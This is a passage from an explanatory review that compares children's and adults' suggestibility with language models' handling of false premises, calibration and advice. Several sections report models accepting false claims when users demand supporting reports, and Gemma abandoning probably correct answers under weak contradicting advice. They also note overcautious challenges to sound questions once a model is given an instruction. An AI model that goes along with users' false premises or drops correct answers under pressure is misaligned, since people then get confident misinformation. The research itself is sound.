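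Interviewers rarely ask witnesses nonsensical questions, but they often ask questions that a witness can't answer. In *Interviewing children and adults* (Waterman, Blades and Spencer, 2001), 128 children aged 5 to 9 and 23 adults heard two short stories and then answered questions about them, half of which the stories gave no answer to. When one of these unanswerable questions asked for a particular detail, most children and most adults said that they didn't know. When one called for a yes or no, most of the children and just over a fifth of the adults gave one. The age difference therefore appeared mainly on yes-or-no questions, where a guess takes only one word and sounds the same as an answer the person knows.

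Children also take account of what the questioner knows. Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2004), in *Indicating when you do not know the answer*, had 149 children aged 5 to 9 watch a staged event, with the interviewer either present or absent. In a later summary of this line of work, Waterman reports that people were more likely to admit not knowing when they believed the interviewer had not seen the event. A child may assume that an adult who was there would ask only questions that have answers. Eight-year-olds gave appropriate answers more often than 6-year-olds.

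Children can accept a false premise even when the question is open, as they did with Binet's. His question may have misled them because buttons normally have thread and any colour would have been plausible, whereas the idea of feet eating breakfast is absurd. People can also go on to repeat their own guesses. Andrews and colleagues cite two studies in which researchers forced adults and children to guess the answers to misleading questions, and both groups tended to repeat the false information in later interviews.

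Evidence from real trials is stronger for an effect of question form than for a steady age trend. Andrews and colleagues analysed the testimony of 56 children aged 5 to 17 in Scottish sexual abuse trials. The children expressed uncertainty more often when lawyers asked them to recall something than when lawyers offered them options. But 13- to 15-year-olds expressed uncertainty less often than either younger or older witnesses. Nobody could check which questions the children were able to answer, so these teenagers may simply have known more.

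### Saying yes

Very young children have a simpler habit that can look like accepting a premise. In *Young Children's Response Tendencies Toward Yes–No Questions Concerning Actions*, Fritzley, Lindsay and Lee (2013) showed 120 children aged 2 to 5, and 30 adults, actions with familiar objects. After rolling a ball, for instance, the experimenter asked "Did I roll the ball?", "Did I bounce the ball?" and "Did I twireno the ball?", the last with an invented verb. The experimenter told everyone three times that they could say "I don't know".

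To separate a habit of saying yes from a lack of knowledge, Fritzley and colleagues counted how many questions a child got right when the correct answer was yes, and subtracted the number the child got right when it was no. A child who always says yes gets the highest possible score, and one who answers every question correctly scores zero. The 2-year-olds were biased towards yes on every kind of question, including those with invented verbs. Older children showed no bias on the sensible questions, because they answered most of them correctly, but they were biased towards no on questions with invented verbs.

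Fritzley and Lee's earlier study of questions about objects, *Do young children always say yes to yes-no questions?* (2003), found the same sequence, with mixed results at age 3. So children have usually lost the bias towards yes by about age 4, well before they stop answering closed questions that have no answer.

The children rarely admitted ignorance, even after they outgrew this bias. Only 1.6% of their answers were "I don't know". None of the 2-year-olds said it, and a third of the 5-year-olds said it at least once. Even the adults, all college students, said it in reply to only 43% of the questions with invented verbs, and otherwise mostly said no. "No" is a reasonable guess, since someone who has just watched a ball roll might suppose that an unfamiliar verb names some other action.

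The bias may be towards agreement rather than the word "yes". In *Young children's activity involvement and responses to yes/no questions*, Persian-speaking preschoolers tended to answer positively worded questions with yes and negatively worded ones with no. Either bias can produce a false confession. In *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds*, 40% of the children who had obeyed an instruction not to peek later said they had peeked. The researchers suspect a bias towards yes, because these children had nothing to confess.

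### What adults overlook

Adults are vulnerable to a different kind of question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although many of them know that the man in the Bible story was Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. In the original experiments, by Erickson and Mattson, participants gave answers like "two" to 52.3% of such questions, even though they knew the relevant facts and had been told that some questions might be unanswerable.

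Politeness is one possible explanation, since people usually assume that a questioner has asked something answerable. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested this by including "can't say" among the four options for every question. They gave 98 students 40 questions, half of them distorted like the one about Moses, so that "can't say" was the correct response. The students still chose the tempting answer for 49% of the distorted questions and "can't say" for only 39%. Some may not have known the facts, since a separate group from the same student population answered about 70% of the underlying questions correctly. In further experiments, the prospect of winning or losing money reduced the illusion only slightly.

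When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. They probably compare only parts of the question with what they remember. Moses resembles Noah closely enough that the rest of the question still brings "two" to mind. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon, the error disappeared.

The position of the false detail also matters. *The "exaptation" of linguistic implicit strategies* argues that listeners examine what a question takes for granted less carefully than what it asks about. The original question asks only how many animals there were. When Erickson and Mattson put the name first and asked whether the whole statement was true or false, errors fell to 26.5%. Closed questions had encouraged children to guess because they only made it easier to answer, but this one reduced errors because it made the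 false detail part of what people had to judge.

### False claims at five strengths

Researchers test whether a language model accepts a false premise by writing a request that assumes a claim they know to be false and checking whether the response corrects it. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, used about 13,000 true and false claims about health, science and general knowledge. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile. For each claim, they wrote five requests that assumed its truth more and more strongly. Another AI model judged whether each response agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral, and its judgements closely matched those of human readers on a sample of about 400.

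The table shows how often three openly available models disputed the false claims, with reasoning off or on. For GPT-OSS, "on" means a medium setting.

| Request | GPT-OSS 20B, off | GPT-OSS 20B, on | Qwen3 8B, off | Qwen3 8B, on | Qwen3 32B, off | Qwen3 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the claim is true | 72.7% | 78.8% | 74.7% | 80.0% | 73.2% | 78.9% |
| Mentions the claim and asks for more | 59.4% | 68.7% | 59.3% | 71.4% | 64.4% | 70.5% |
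| Treats it as established and asks for evidence | 47.9% | 63.4% | 61.7% | 69.5% | 65.1% | 67.9% |
| Asks for an article supporting it | 30.0% | 50.2% | 41.4% | 59.8% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| Demands a report confirming it | 15.5% | 29.6% | 36.5% | 55.2% | 46.5% | 52.9% |

More than half of the fall for GPT-OSS without reasoning comes in the last two rows, where the request is for a piece of writing that argues one side of the question. A model that writes it may simply be following instructions, much as a debater argues an assigned case. But mentioning the false claim in a request that asked only for more information already lowered the rate by 13 percentage points.

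The same wording made models more accurate on true claims. GPT-OSS without reasoning agreed with 46.8% of these when the request was neutral and 75.7% when it was a demand. Fritzley's subtraction, applied here as accuracy on true claims minus accuracy on false ones, gives −26 points for the neutral request and +60 for the demand. A 2-year-old leans towards yes whatever the question, whereas this model leaned towards disagreement unless the wording invited it to agree. The measure is rougher for models because they can also give neutral answers.

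Size made little difference. Averaged over the five requests, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without reasoning disputed 54.7% of the false claims, and the 32-billion-parameter model disputed 59.7%. Turning on reasoning raised the smaller model's rate to 67.2%, a larger gain than quadrupling its size did. With reasoning on in both, the larger model was marginally worse, at 66.3%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model than Gemini 2.5 Flash, disputed about the same share of false claims as Flash with reasoning (73.7% against 73.2%) and a slightly lower share without it (68.6% against 71.6%).

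Reasoning made models accept false premises less often, but it did not eliminate the problem. With reasoning at its usual setting, models still failed to dispute between 37% and 70% of the false claims when the user demanded a report. They also gave fewer neutral answers, so their wrong answers tended to sound more certain. Sathyanathan and colleagues found doubts in the reasoning behind 57% of a sample of responses that supported false claims, which raises the question of whether the models could have detected the problem.

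Size may help a little more in a longer exchange, as it did with the false-premise questions in SYCON-Bench.

### When the facts are in the prompt

A model should be better able to reject a false premise when its prompt contains the correct information. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, wrote a program to generate an encyclopedia of 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, so no model could have learned the facts in training. He placed extracts of up to 512,000 tokens (short units of text) in the prompts of Claude, Gemini and Qwen models. He asked about facts in the extract and facts missing from it, and he also asked questions that contained a false premise.

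The models accepted the false premises in at most 8.3% of cases and never made up a missing fact in 5,760 attempts. As the extract approached the maximum length a model could handle, refusals to answer rose instead, from 0% to between 79% and 90%. Waterman's younger participants had also just heard the relevant material, but they behaved quite differently when a closed question went beyond that material.

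The low rate of agreement near the limit overstates how well the models resist false premises, because a model that refuses to answer can't accept one. But the rate was also low for short extracts, where the models recalled facts almost perfectly. A premise about an invented guild has no support outside the extract, while a false claim about the Sphinx may seem plausible because of other things a model has learned. Eliav's results therefore don't contradict those of Sathyanathan and colleagues, but they suggest that models reject a false premise more easily when they can check it against a text.

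### Nonsense questions for models

Peter Gostev built BullshitBench, a test for models that resembles Waterman's nonsense questions. Its 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics use real technical terms but make no sense. For instance, one legal question depends on the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution, which is not a real legal measure. Three AI models judge whether each response clearly rejects the question, raises a problem but answers anyway, or accepts the nonsense.

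Arena, a website that ranks AI models, reports that clear rejections ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Among models whose developers publish their size, larger ones generally did better, but the exceptions are large.

| Model | Total parameters | Clear rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 3% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 300B | 4% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 397B | 78% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685B | 13% |

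Newer models usually did better than older ones from the same developer. OpenAI's rate rose from 12% for GPT-4o to 48% for GPT-5.4. Google's rose from 15% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 48% for Gemini 3 Pro, then fell to 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's models improved most, from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to at least 74% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. One of the three judges was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which might favour Anthropic's style of answer, but the other two came from OpenAI and Google.

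These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a rejection. When Gemini 2.0 Flash received the question about fiduciary intensity, it pointed out that this was not a standard legal term and then offered a definition. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* notes that all three judges still gave the response the lowest score. Gostev's documentation for BullshitBench v2 (2026) reports that the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. Its rejection rate is therefore 34% or 73%, depending on whether partial challenges count.

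Anthropic also runs its own tests of whether models reject false premises, and covers them in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on testing that accompanies the model. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card, Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 76.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 56.7%. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so this is consistent with larger models doing better, but Haiku 4.5 is also from an earlier generation than Opus 4.6. Anthropic made the test harder for this card, so these figures can't be compared with those in earlier cards.

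Search tools may help models reject false premises where training has not. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about nonexistent concepts, which its researchers generate and check against a very large collection of web pages. They observed informally that chatbots with web search often declined to answer, probably because the search found nothing. This fits Eliav's results, since in both cases the model has something to check the premise against.

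### What makes models reject a premise

Training appears to matter more than size in whether a model rejects nonsense questions. Qwen 3.5 rejected six times as many as DeepSeek V3.2, a larger model. Arena concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense and that the ability does not simply emerge with scale. This is a reasonable reading of Anthropic's rapid improvement, but Arena inferred it from the scores and did not compare training methods. Testing it would require training the same model with and without examples of nonsense, then comparing the two versions on a different kind of nonsense. The test would also need sensible questions, because a model that rejected everything would score 100% on BullshitBench.

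Reasoning made every model that Sathyanathan and colleagues tested better at disputing false claims, but on BullshitBench it gave no reliable benefit and made several model families worse. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to construct an answer. This would do less harm when the premise is a factual claim, because a model thinking about the Sphinx may recall its real location, whereas fiduciary intensity has no correct value to find. The scoring may also contribute, since a model that thinks longer may find a helpful way to reinterpret a nonsensical question, which doesn't count as a clear rejection.

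How much people improve between preschool and adulthood likewise depends on the kind of premise. The bias towards yes is gone by school age, and adults guess at unanswerable closed questions much less often than children do, but adults still fall for the Moses question. A single figure for premise acceptance, in people or in models, therefore depends on the mix of absurd, unanswerable and nearly true questions in the test. The Sphinx claim is closer to the Moses question than to a question about angry jumpers, and the Qwen3 models gained little from size on false claims of this sort.

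None of the studies described here tested models on the same unanswerable question in both closed and open form, as Waterman and colleagues did with children. The nearest evidence is in the first row of Sathyanathan and colleagues' table. The request in that row was a yes-or-no question, the form that children handle worst, yet all the models disputed false claims most often when given it. The question also did not assume that the claim was true, so the benefit may have come from that rather than from the closed form. The Moses experiments support this explanation, because adults also made fewer errors when asked whether the false statement itself was true. A user who is unsure of a claim would therefore do better to ask a model whether it is true than to ask for supporting evidence.

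## Metacognition: knowing what one knows

Most of the children who answered Waterman's nonsense questions knew enough to reject them but did not use that knowledge. People can accept a suggestion either because they see nothing wrong with it or despite doubting it. With age, children get better at both noticing doubt and acting on it. Researchers can tell more clearly from larger language models than from smaller ones whether an answer is right, but there is less evidence that larger models are better at withholding an answer when they should.

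### Judging how sure one is

A child who can tell which answers they are unsure of could withhold them. *Developmental changes in uncertainty monitoring during an event recall task* (von der Linden and Roebers, 2006) examined when this ability appears. The researchers showed a seven-minute film about a treasure hunt to 60 children aged 7 and 60 aged 9. Two weeks later, an interviewer asked each child neutral and misleading questions. One misleading question suggested that the children in the film had used candles to see in the dark, when they had used torches. The children then pointed to a card to show whether they were "really sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of each answer.

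After neutral questions, both 7- and 9-year-olds were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. After misleading questions about things the film had shown, only the 9-year-olds showed this difference, and the 7-year-olds could not reliably tell which suggestions they had been wrong to accept. Some of the children had first watched an adult use the whole confidence scale, including "not sure", but this did not help them.

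The earlier studies that von der Linden and Roebers review suggest that children come to doubt their wrong answers more as they get older. Primary school children are about as confident as adults in their correct answers, but more confident in their wrong ones. The age at which doubt becomes useful depends on the interview. In one earlier study, even 10-year-olds had trouble telling their right answers from their wrong ones after misleading questions. Children do better when an interview mixes misleading questions with neutral ones, as von der Linden and Roebers's did.

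### "I would remember that"

People can also reject a suggestion by reasoning about what they would remember. Someone with no memory of being attacked by a bird can conclude that it never happened, because they would remember it. Having no memory of a summer craft class is much weaker evidence that they never took one, because they could have forgotten it.

Ghetti and Alexander (2004), in *If It Happened, I Would Remember It*, tested who uses this inference. They interviewed 40 people in each of four age groups about eight childhood events, four of which had never happened, and told them that a parent had described all eight. Some of the false events were more striking than others, and the interviewer said they had happened either at age 3 or more recently (a year ago for the children, age 8 for the undergraduates). Participants rejected the false events at these rates.

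| Age | At age 3, less striking | At age 3, striking | More recent, less striking | More recent, striking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 47% | 52% | 75% |
| 7 | 71% | 62% | 82% | 89% |
| 9 | 62% | 72% | 75% | 97% |
| Undergraduates | 60% | 81% | 89% | 95% |

Overall, the 5-year-olds rejected 51% of the false events, the 7-year-olds 76%, the 9-year-olds 77% and the undergraduates 82%. Every group denied only 7% to 13% of the events that had happened, so the older groups' higher rejection rates did not simply reflect a greater tendency to say no.

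In a separate study, 5-year-olds had already rated striking events as easier to remember than ordinary ones, but they seem to have used this knowledge only for supposedly recent events. When the event was supposed to have happened at age 3, only the 9-year-olds and undergraduates rejected striking events more often than ordinary ones.

But this inference can't explain most of the improvement between ages 5 and 7. For events at age 3, the 7-year-olds did far better than the 5-year-olds without rejecting more of the striking ones. They may have been more willing to contradict what a parent had supposedly said, or better at noticing that they remembered nothing.

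### Keeping track of the source

Rosendaul and colleagues report that source monitoring improves from early childhood into young adulthood and then declines from about age 50. They attribute the errors in the Sam Stone experiment to poor source monitoring, but many of the children could separate hearsay from observation when asked. Among the 3- and 4-year-olds who had heard both the stories and the suggestions, 72% blamed Stone for the damage but only 44% said they had seen him do it. Those 44% either could not tell what they had heard from what they had seen or were still going along with the interviewer.

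Young children are worse at remembering who gave them information when the sources are alike. In one experiment, 4-year-olds remembered the source as well as older children and adults when the two actors were a man and a woman, but did worse when the actors were more alike. People also confuse two sources more often when they offer similar information, or when the information from both arrives close together.

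### Permission to say "I don't know"

If children guess because they think an adult expects an answer, permission not to answer should help. Waterman and Blades (2011), in *Helping children correctly say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions*, interviewed 6- and 8-year-olds about an event in their classroom and included questions the children lacked the information to answer. Instructions before the interview led the younger children to say "I don't know" to more of these questions, without reducing how many answerable questions they got right. These children must have had some idea of which questions they couldn't answer. In a second experiment, children who first told the story in their own words were also better at admitting ignorance on yes-or-no questions, so pressure from adults was not the only problem.

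Permission to say "I don't know" helped younger children less in *Don't know responding in young maltreated children* (McWilliams, Williams and colleagues, 2021). Among maltreated children aged 4 to 7, instructions about saying "I don't know" reduced both wrong and right answers, including right answers that corrected the interviewer. Telling the children to correct the interviewer did not prevent this loss of right answers. Such an instruction makes a child more cautious, which improves accuracy only if the child can tell where caution is needed.

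Telling children that they can say "I don't know" may also do little in a real investigation. Earhart, La Rooy and colleagues (2014), in *An Examination of "Don't Know" Responses in Forensic Interviews with Children*, studied 76 transcripts of interviews with children aged 4 to 13 who had alleged sexual abuse. Half of the interviewers had given this instruction. The children who received it said "I don't know" no more often than the other children, who were matched to them by age and type of abuse.

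None of the interviewers had let the child practise, and in laboratory studies practice makes the greatest difference. The interviewers also rejected nearly 30% of "don't know" answers, usually by asking about the same topic in a more suggestive way. The children often answered these follow-up questions, although they had just said they didn't know.

### Calibration in language models

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days to which they give a 70% chance of rain. For a language model, the usual measure of confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen answer. Researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct:

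calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

A badly calibrated model can still be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Like AUROC, the test of 7- and 9-year-olds measured whether they were more confident when they were right.

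In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Calibration improved with model size, up to 52 billion parameters. Taken alone, this improvement would resemble the trend in children.

Post-training can worsen calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports a calibration error of 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained version on a set of exam questions. In Yao and colleagues' work on margins, post-training made models much firmer in their answers without making them much more accurate. That change would make a well-calibrated base model overconfident.

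Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, had to correct for overconfidence of this kind in Google's Gemma 3 12B. They divided the model's log-odds by 3.3, which lowers a stated confidence of 96% to 72%. They did not test the base model, so the correction isn't evidence that post-training caused the overconfidence.

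Dividing every log-odds by the same number doesn't change how the answers rank by certainty. After the correction, the AUROC on the researchers' geography questions was 0.88. Gemma was usually less certain of its wrong answers than its right ones, and its raw probabilities only understated how uncertain it should have been.

### Asking a model whether a question is sound

A model's confidence in its answer is little help in detecting a faulty question. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five post-trained models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions that people had asked on Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. The models' confidence barely differed between the two halves, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.58.

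Asking the models directly worked slightly better. Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and the unsound ones 0.84, but it still classified most of the unsound questions as sound.

Wagner also tried to read the information from inside the models. A network computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, as it processes a question. A simple classifier, or probe, can learn to separate sound from unsound questions using these numbers alone. The table gives the AUROC for each model. The last column shows, for a different set of questions, how well a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly.

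| Model | Asked whether the question is sound | Probe for false premises | Probe for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The probe for false premises did better than the models' own verdicts in every case, but its performance varied little with model size. Some of its success may come from the questions' wording, because a classifier that saw only the words scored 0.59. The probe for correct answers did much better at 7 billion parameters than at 3 billion, but its scores are rough because each model answered at most 150 answerable questions and got fewer than half of them right.

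These poor verdicts seem to conflict with the results of Sathyanathan and colleagues, whose models disputed false claims most often when the user simply asked whether the claim was true. But the tasks differ. A question such as "Is the Great Sphinx east of the Nile?" states the claim to check, while a model judging whether a whole question is sound must first find the assumption that might be false. Most of Wagner's models were also smaller.

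Wagner then gave two of the models an instruction much like the ones psychologists give children. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B explicitly challenged none of 120 false premises. When instructed to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of 120 sound questions, for instance by denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. With the same instruction, Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions. The instruction made both models challenge more questions without making them more discerning, much as the instructions given to maltreated children reduced their right answers as well as their wrong ones.

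The results improved when the probe decided which questions got the instruction. Llama then challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound questions. When Wagner gave the instruction to the same number of questions at random, the rates were 26% and 20%. Llama's hidden states therefore contained information that could have improved its answers. But a probe is a separate tool that a researcher trains, so its success does not show that the model could have used that information without the probe.

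### Changing an answer after advice

Kumaran and colleagues directly tested whether a model uses its confidence when somebody disagrees. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, and the researchers recorded its confidence. A second prompt then gave Gemma advice from a fictitious model, along with that model's supposed accuracy. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, contradicted it or was blank.

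With only two options and an independent adviser, the ideal rule is simple: switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than one's own confidence. Suppose that a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The chance that the model was right becomes

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

so it should become less confident but keep its answer. Gemma switched far too readily, at least when it couldn't see its first answer.

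| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence needed to keep the answer, ideally | Confidence at which Gemma kept half its answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on these questions is no better than a coin flip, yet Gemma followed its advice and changed many answers that were probably right. Gemma's switching still depended on its confidence. It nearly always switched when its confidence was below each threshold, and abruptly stopped switching above it. When the adviser's stated accuracy was above 70%, Gemma switched almost every time. This may be why a model keeps a firm answer after a weak suggestion but sometimes gives it up when a user flatly objects.

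On average across all levels of accuracy, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and agreeing advice only about 1.1 times as far as it should have. GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight. Kumaran and colleagues point out that ordinary sycophancy should exaggerate the effects of both kinds of advice. The adviser was also another model, so deferring to it would not obviously have pleased the user. They suggest that preference training may have made models too sensitive to contradiction, but they did not test any model without that training.

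### Telling a user's claim from the model's own knowledge

A child in a suggestibility experiment has to remember, perhaps weeks later, whether a detail came from the event or from an interviewer. A model's task is easier in one respect, because the user's claim is still in the prompt and is marked as the user's.

Models can use such labels. Gemma changed its answer in 13% of cases when it could see its own first answer, compared with 33% when it could not. The effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. It then changed its answer in 33% of cases when the first answer was visible and 31% when it was hidden. The same text influenced Gemma differently depending on whose answer it was supposed to be, which is at least a basic form of source monitoring.

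This ability did not improve Gemma's judgement. Seeing its own earlier answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, even though the answer came from knowledge it still had and so was not new evidence. Adults have a similar bias towards options they have already chosen.

A model's knowledge is in its parameters and the user's claim is in the prompt, but both feed into a single set of probabilities for the next word, which makes their influences hard to separate. If a user claims the answer is Sydney and the model gives Sydney a probability of 62%, that number doesn't show how much of it comes from the claim. A researcher can measure the claim's effect by deleting it and asking again, but the model can't run that comparison within the conversation.

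Yao and colleagues found that merely mentioning an option swayed the models they tested, which is some sign that models confuse the influences on their answers. A model that perfectly tracked where its beliefs came from would give a bare mention no weight. But the models may simply tend to repeat recent text, rather than confuse where a belief came from.

A closer equivalent of the question put to the Sam Stone children would be to ask a model that has accepted a false claim whether it had any grounds for it other than the user's word. If the model said it had none, it would be like a child who says "I only heard about it". If it invented a textbook or a memory of its training, its source monitoring would have failed. None of the studies described here ran this test.

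### Having doubts and acting on them

Children seem to notice doubt before they can act on it. The 5-year-olds in Ghetti and Alexander's research knew which events were memorable but used this knowledge only when the event was recent. Von der Linden and Roebers describe work in which children could judge how well they had learned something before they could use that judgement to choose what to study longer. Children then get better at acting on doubt as they grow older. Ghetti and Alexander cite an experiment in which children aged 7 to 12 reported more accurately when they were allowed to withhold doubtful answers, or when they lost money for wrong ones, and the older children benefited more.

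The evidence on models is more uneven. Wagner's probes for correct answers suggest that the signal gets clearer with size, at least up to about 8 billion parameters. Seo and colleagues found that in most model families, larger models were more selective about which suggestions they accepted, as one would expect if they used their doubt to choose between answers.

Sathyanathan and colleagues cite two studies in which reasoning models were less likely than other models to decline unanswerable questions. One of them, *AbstentionBench* (2025) by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, also found that larger models did little better than small ones.

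Sathyanathan and colleagues examined the reasoning of models that voiced uncertainty but went on to support a false claim. In most cases, the models made small factual mistakes while assembling evidence for the claim, then built on those mistakes until they reached a confident conclusion. Graders usually reward a model for reaching one correct final answer, so it may seldom have had reason to say "I don't know". An instruction was enough to make the 6-year-olds in Waterman and Blades's study admit ignorance more often, because they could already tell which questions they couldn't answer. But an instruction made Wagner's models challenge good and bad questions alike. Those models would probably need training that makes their answers reflect their doubts, as well as better instructions.

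## When more knowledge makes a suggestion more effective

Stronger memories and better metacognition help older children reject suggestions. In a developmental reversal, however, knowing more makes older people more likely to err. The counterpart in language models is inverse scaling, in which a behaviour gets worse as models become larger or more capable. Researchers have reported inverse scaling involving false claims and wrong hints, but there is little evidence that these cases have the same cause as the human reversals.

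### Remembering a word that nobody said

The best-known reversal occurs without any suggestion, in the Deese-Roediger-McDermott procedure. People hear a list of words that all relate to one missing word, then take a memory test. *Who is the better eyewitness?* (Otgaar, Howe and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of "baker", "dough", "knife" and "flour" for the missing word "bread". People often remember hearing the missing word about as frequently as the words on the list.

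Adults are more prone to this illusion than children. In 2016, Otgaar and colleagues tested three age groups with ten-word lists. On the emotionally neutral lists, 6- and 7-year-olds falsely recognised the missing word 30% of the time, 11- and 12-year-olds 61% and adults 69%. The adults also remembered the lists best, recognising 75% of the words that were on them, compared with 35% for the youngest children.

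One of the two main explanations is fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store an experience in two forms: a verbatim trace of its surface details, such as the exact words, and a gist trace of its meaning. Someone who clearly remembers the exact words can recognize that "bread" wasn't on the list, but someone who can't retrieve them has to rely on the gist, which "bread" fits. Young children are worse at working out what the words have in common, so the gist misleads them less.

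Associative-activation theory focuses on the links between concepts. Hearing "dough" activates related concepts, including "bread", which is not on the list. Several other words on the list activate "bread" again, and by the end it is active enough for a person to mistake it for a word they heard. Children have fewer of these links, and activation spreads along them more slowly, so less of it reaches "bread".

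Both theories predict that this kind of error will increase with age, which makes the theories hard to tell apart in practice. Associative-activation theory also predicts that material with a single theme should mislead people more than material with several, because the activation is less dispersed. Both theories apply beyond word lists. Lyons, Ghetti and Cornoldi showed children and adults photographs of familiar routines, such as eating in a restaurant. The photographs might show somebody wiping up water, but not anyone knocking over a glass. The older the participants were, the more often they falsely remembered seeing the cause.

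### Suggestions that fit the event

Otgaar and colleagues then tested whether false suggestions could produce the same reversal. They first asked adults what words such as "pistol" brought to mind in the setting of a robbery. They put the most common answers, including a black jacket and a hat, into a video of a cafeteria robbery but left out the pistol. After watching the video, participants heard a recorded witness mention the pistol and then said which things they had seen themselves. A second video, of a postman delivering mail, used the same procedure. The third and fourth experiments used a new video of a bank robbery and tested memory a day later.

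The table shows how often each age group falsely recognised the suggested details. Central details were related to the theme of the video, as a pistol is to a robbery, and peripheral details were not.

| Experiment and video | Ages | Central details | Peripheral details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, postman | 6–7 / 11–12 / adults | 70% / 80% / 46% | 30% / 58% / 29% |
| 1, cafeteria robbery | 6–7 / 11–12 / adults | 12% / 46% / 48% | 58% / 74% / 56% |
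| 2, cafeteria robbery | 4–6 / 7–9 / 10–12 | 30% / 62% / 57% | 57% / 72% / 74% |
| 3, bank robbery | 7–8 / adults | 80% / 57% | 70% / 75% |
| 4, bank robbery | 4–5 / 7–8 / 11–12 | 66% / 88% / 73% | 53% / 70% / 82% |

In every comparison between groups of children, the youngest group accepted the fewest false details. The comparison with adults is much less clear. Adults accepted far more false details than the youngest children only when the details were central to the cafeteria robbery video, and they accepted far fewer when the details were central to the other two videos.

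The researchers' main analysis gives stronger evidence of a reversal because it adjusts for how readily each group said yes to anything. In the fourth experiment, for example, 4- and 5-year-olds claimed to have seen 23% of items unrelated to the video, compared with 4% for the older children. After this adjustment, Otgaar and colleagues counted reversals in 12 of 14 comparisons. That count is generous because it includes the postman video, where they say the increase with age was not statistically significant.

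Only the first experiment measured how many of these errors the suggestion caused, by playing some participants a witness account without the false details. Adults wrongly recognised 33% of the false central details about the cafeteria robbery without the suggestion and 48% with it. Among 6- and 7-year-olds, the figure fell from 42% to 12%. This fall may be chance, because each figure comes from only about a dozen children. In the other three experiments everyone heard the false details, so the results don't show how many errors people would have made without the suggestion.

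In the third and fourth experiments, half of the participants received the false details from an interviewer instead of a recorded witness. For instance, the interviewer asked what colour the robber's pistol was, the same kind of question as Binet's about the thread. Since young children tend to defer to adults, the researchers expected the interviewer's questions to bring back the usual decline in suggestibility with age, but they made no clear difference. Poor source monitoring can't explain the reversal either, because young children are worse at it than adults and should have made more errors.

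In a follow-up study, *Eliminating age differences in children's and adults' suggestibility and memory conformity effects*, Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2017) told stories full of related details to 33 children aged 7 to 9 and 39 adults, then gave them false information that fitted the stories. The two groups were equally suggestible. In a second experiment, pairs of participants saw two versions of a picture, each with details the other lacked, but believed they had seen the same one. They recalled the picture together and then alone. Children and adults picked up false details from their partners equally often, but after a correction for response bias, adults did so more often. False details that fit an event can therefore remove children's usual greater suggestibility, but they don't always make adults the more suggestible group.

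It is also unclear whether the word lists and the suggestions produce errors through the same process. In the 2016 experiments, people who made more errors on the lists tended to accept more suggestions, with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4 after the researchers controlled for age. But Otgaar and colleagues acknowledge in their 2018 review that other recent research found no meaningful relation.

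### Each child's own associations

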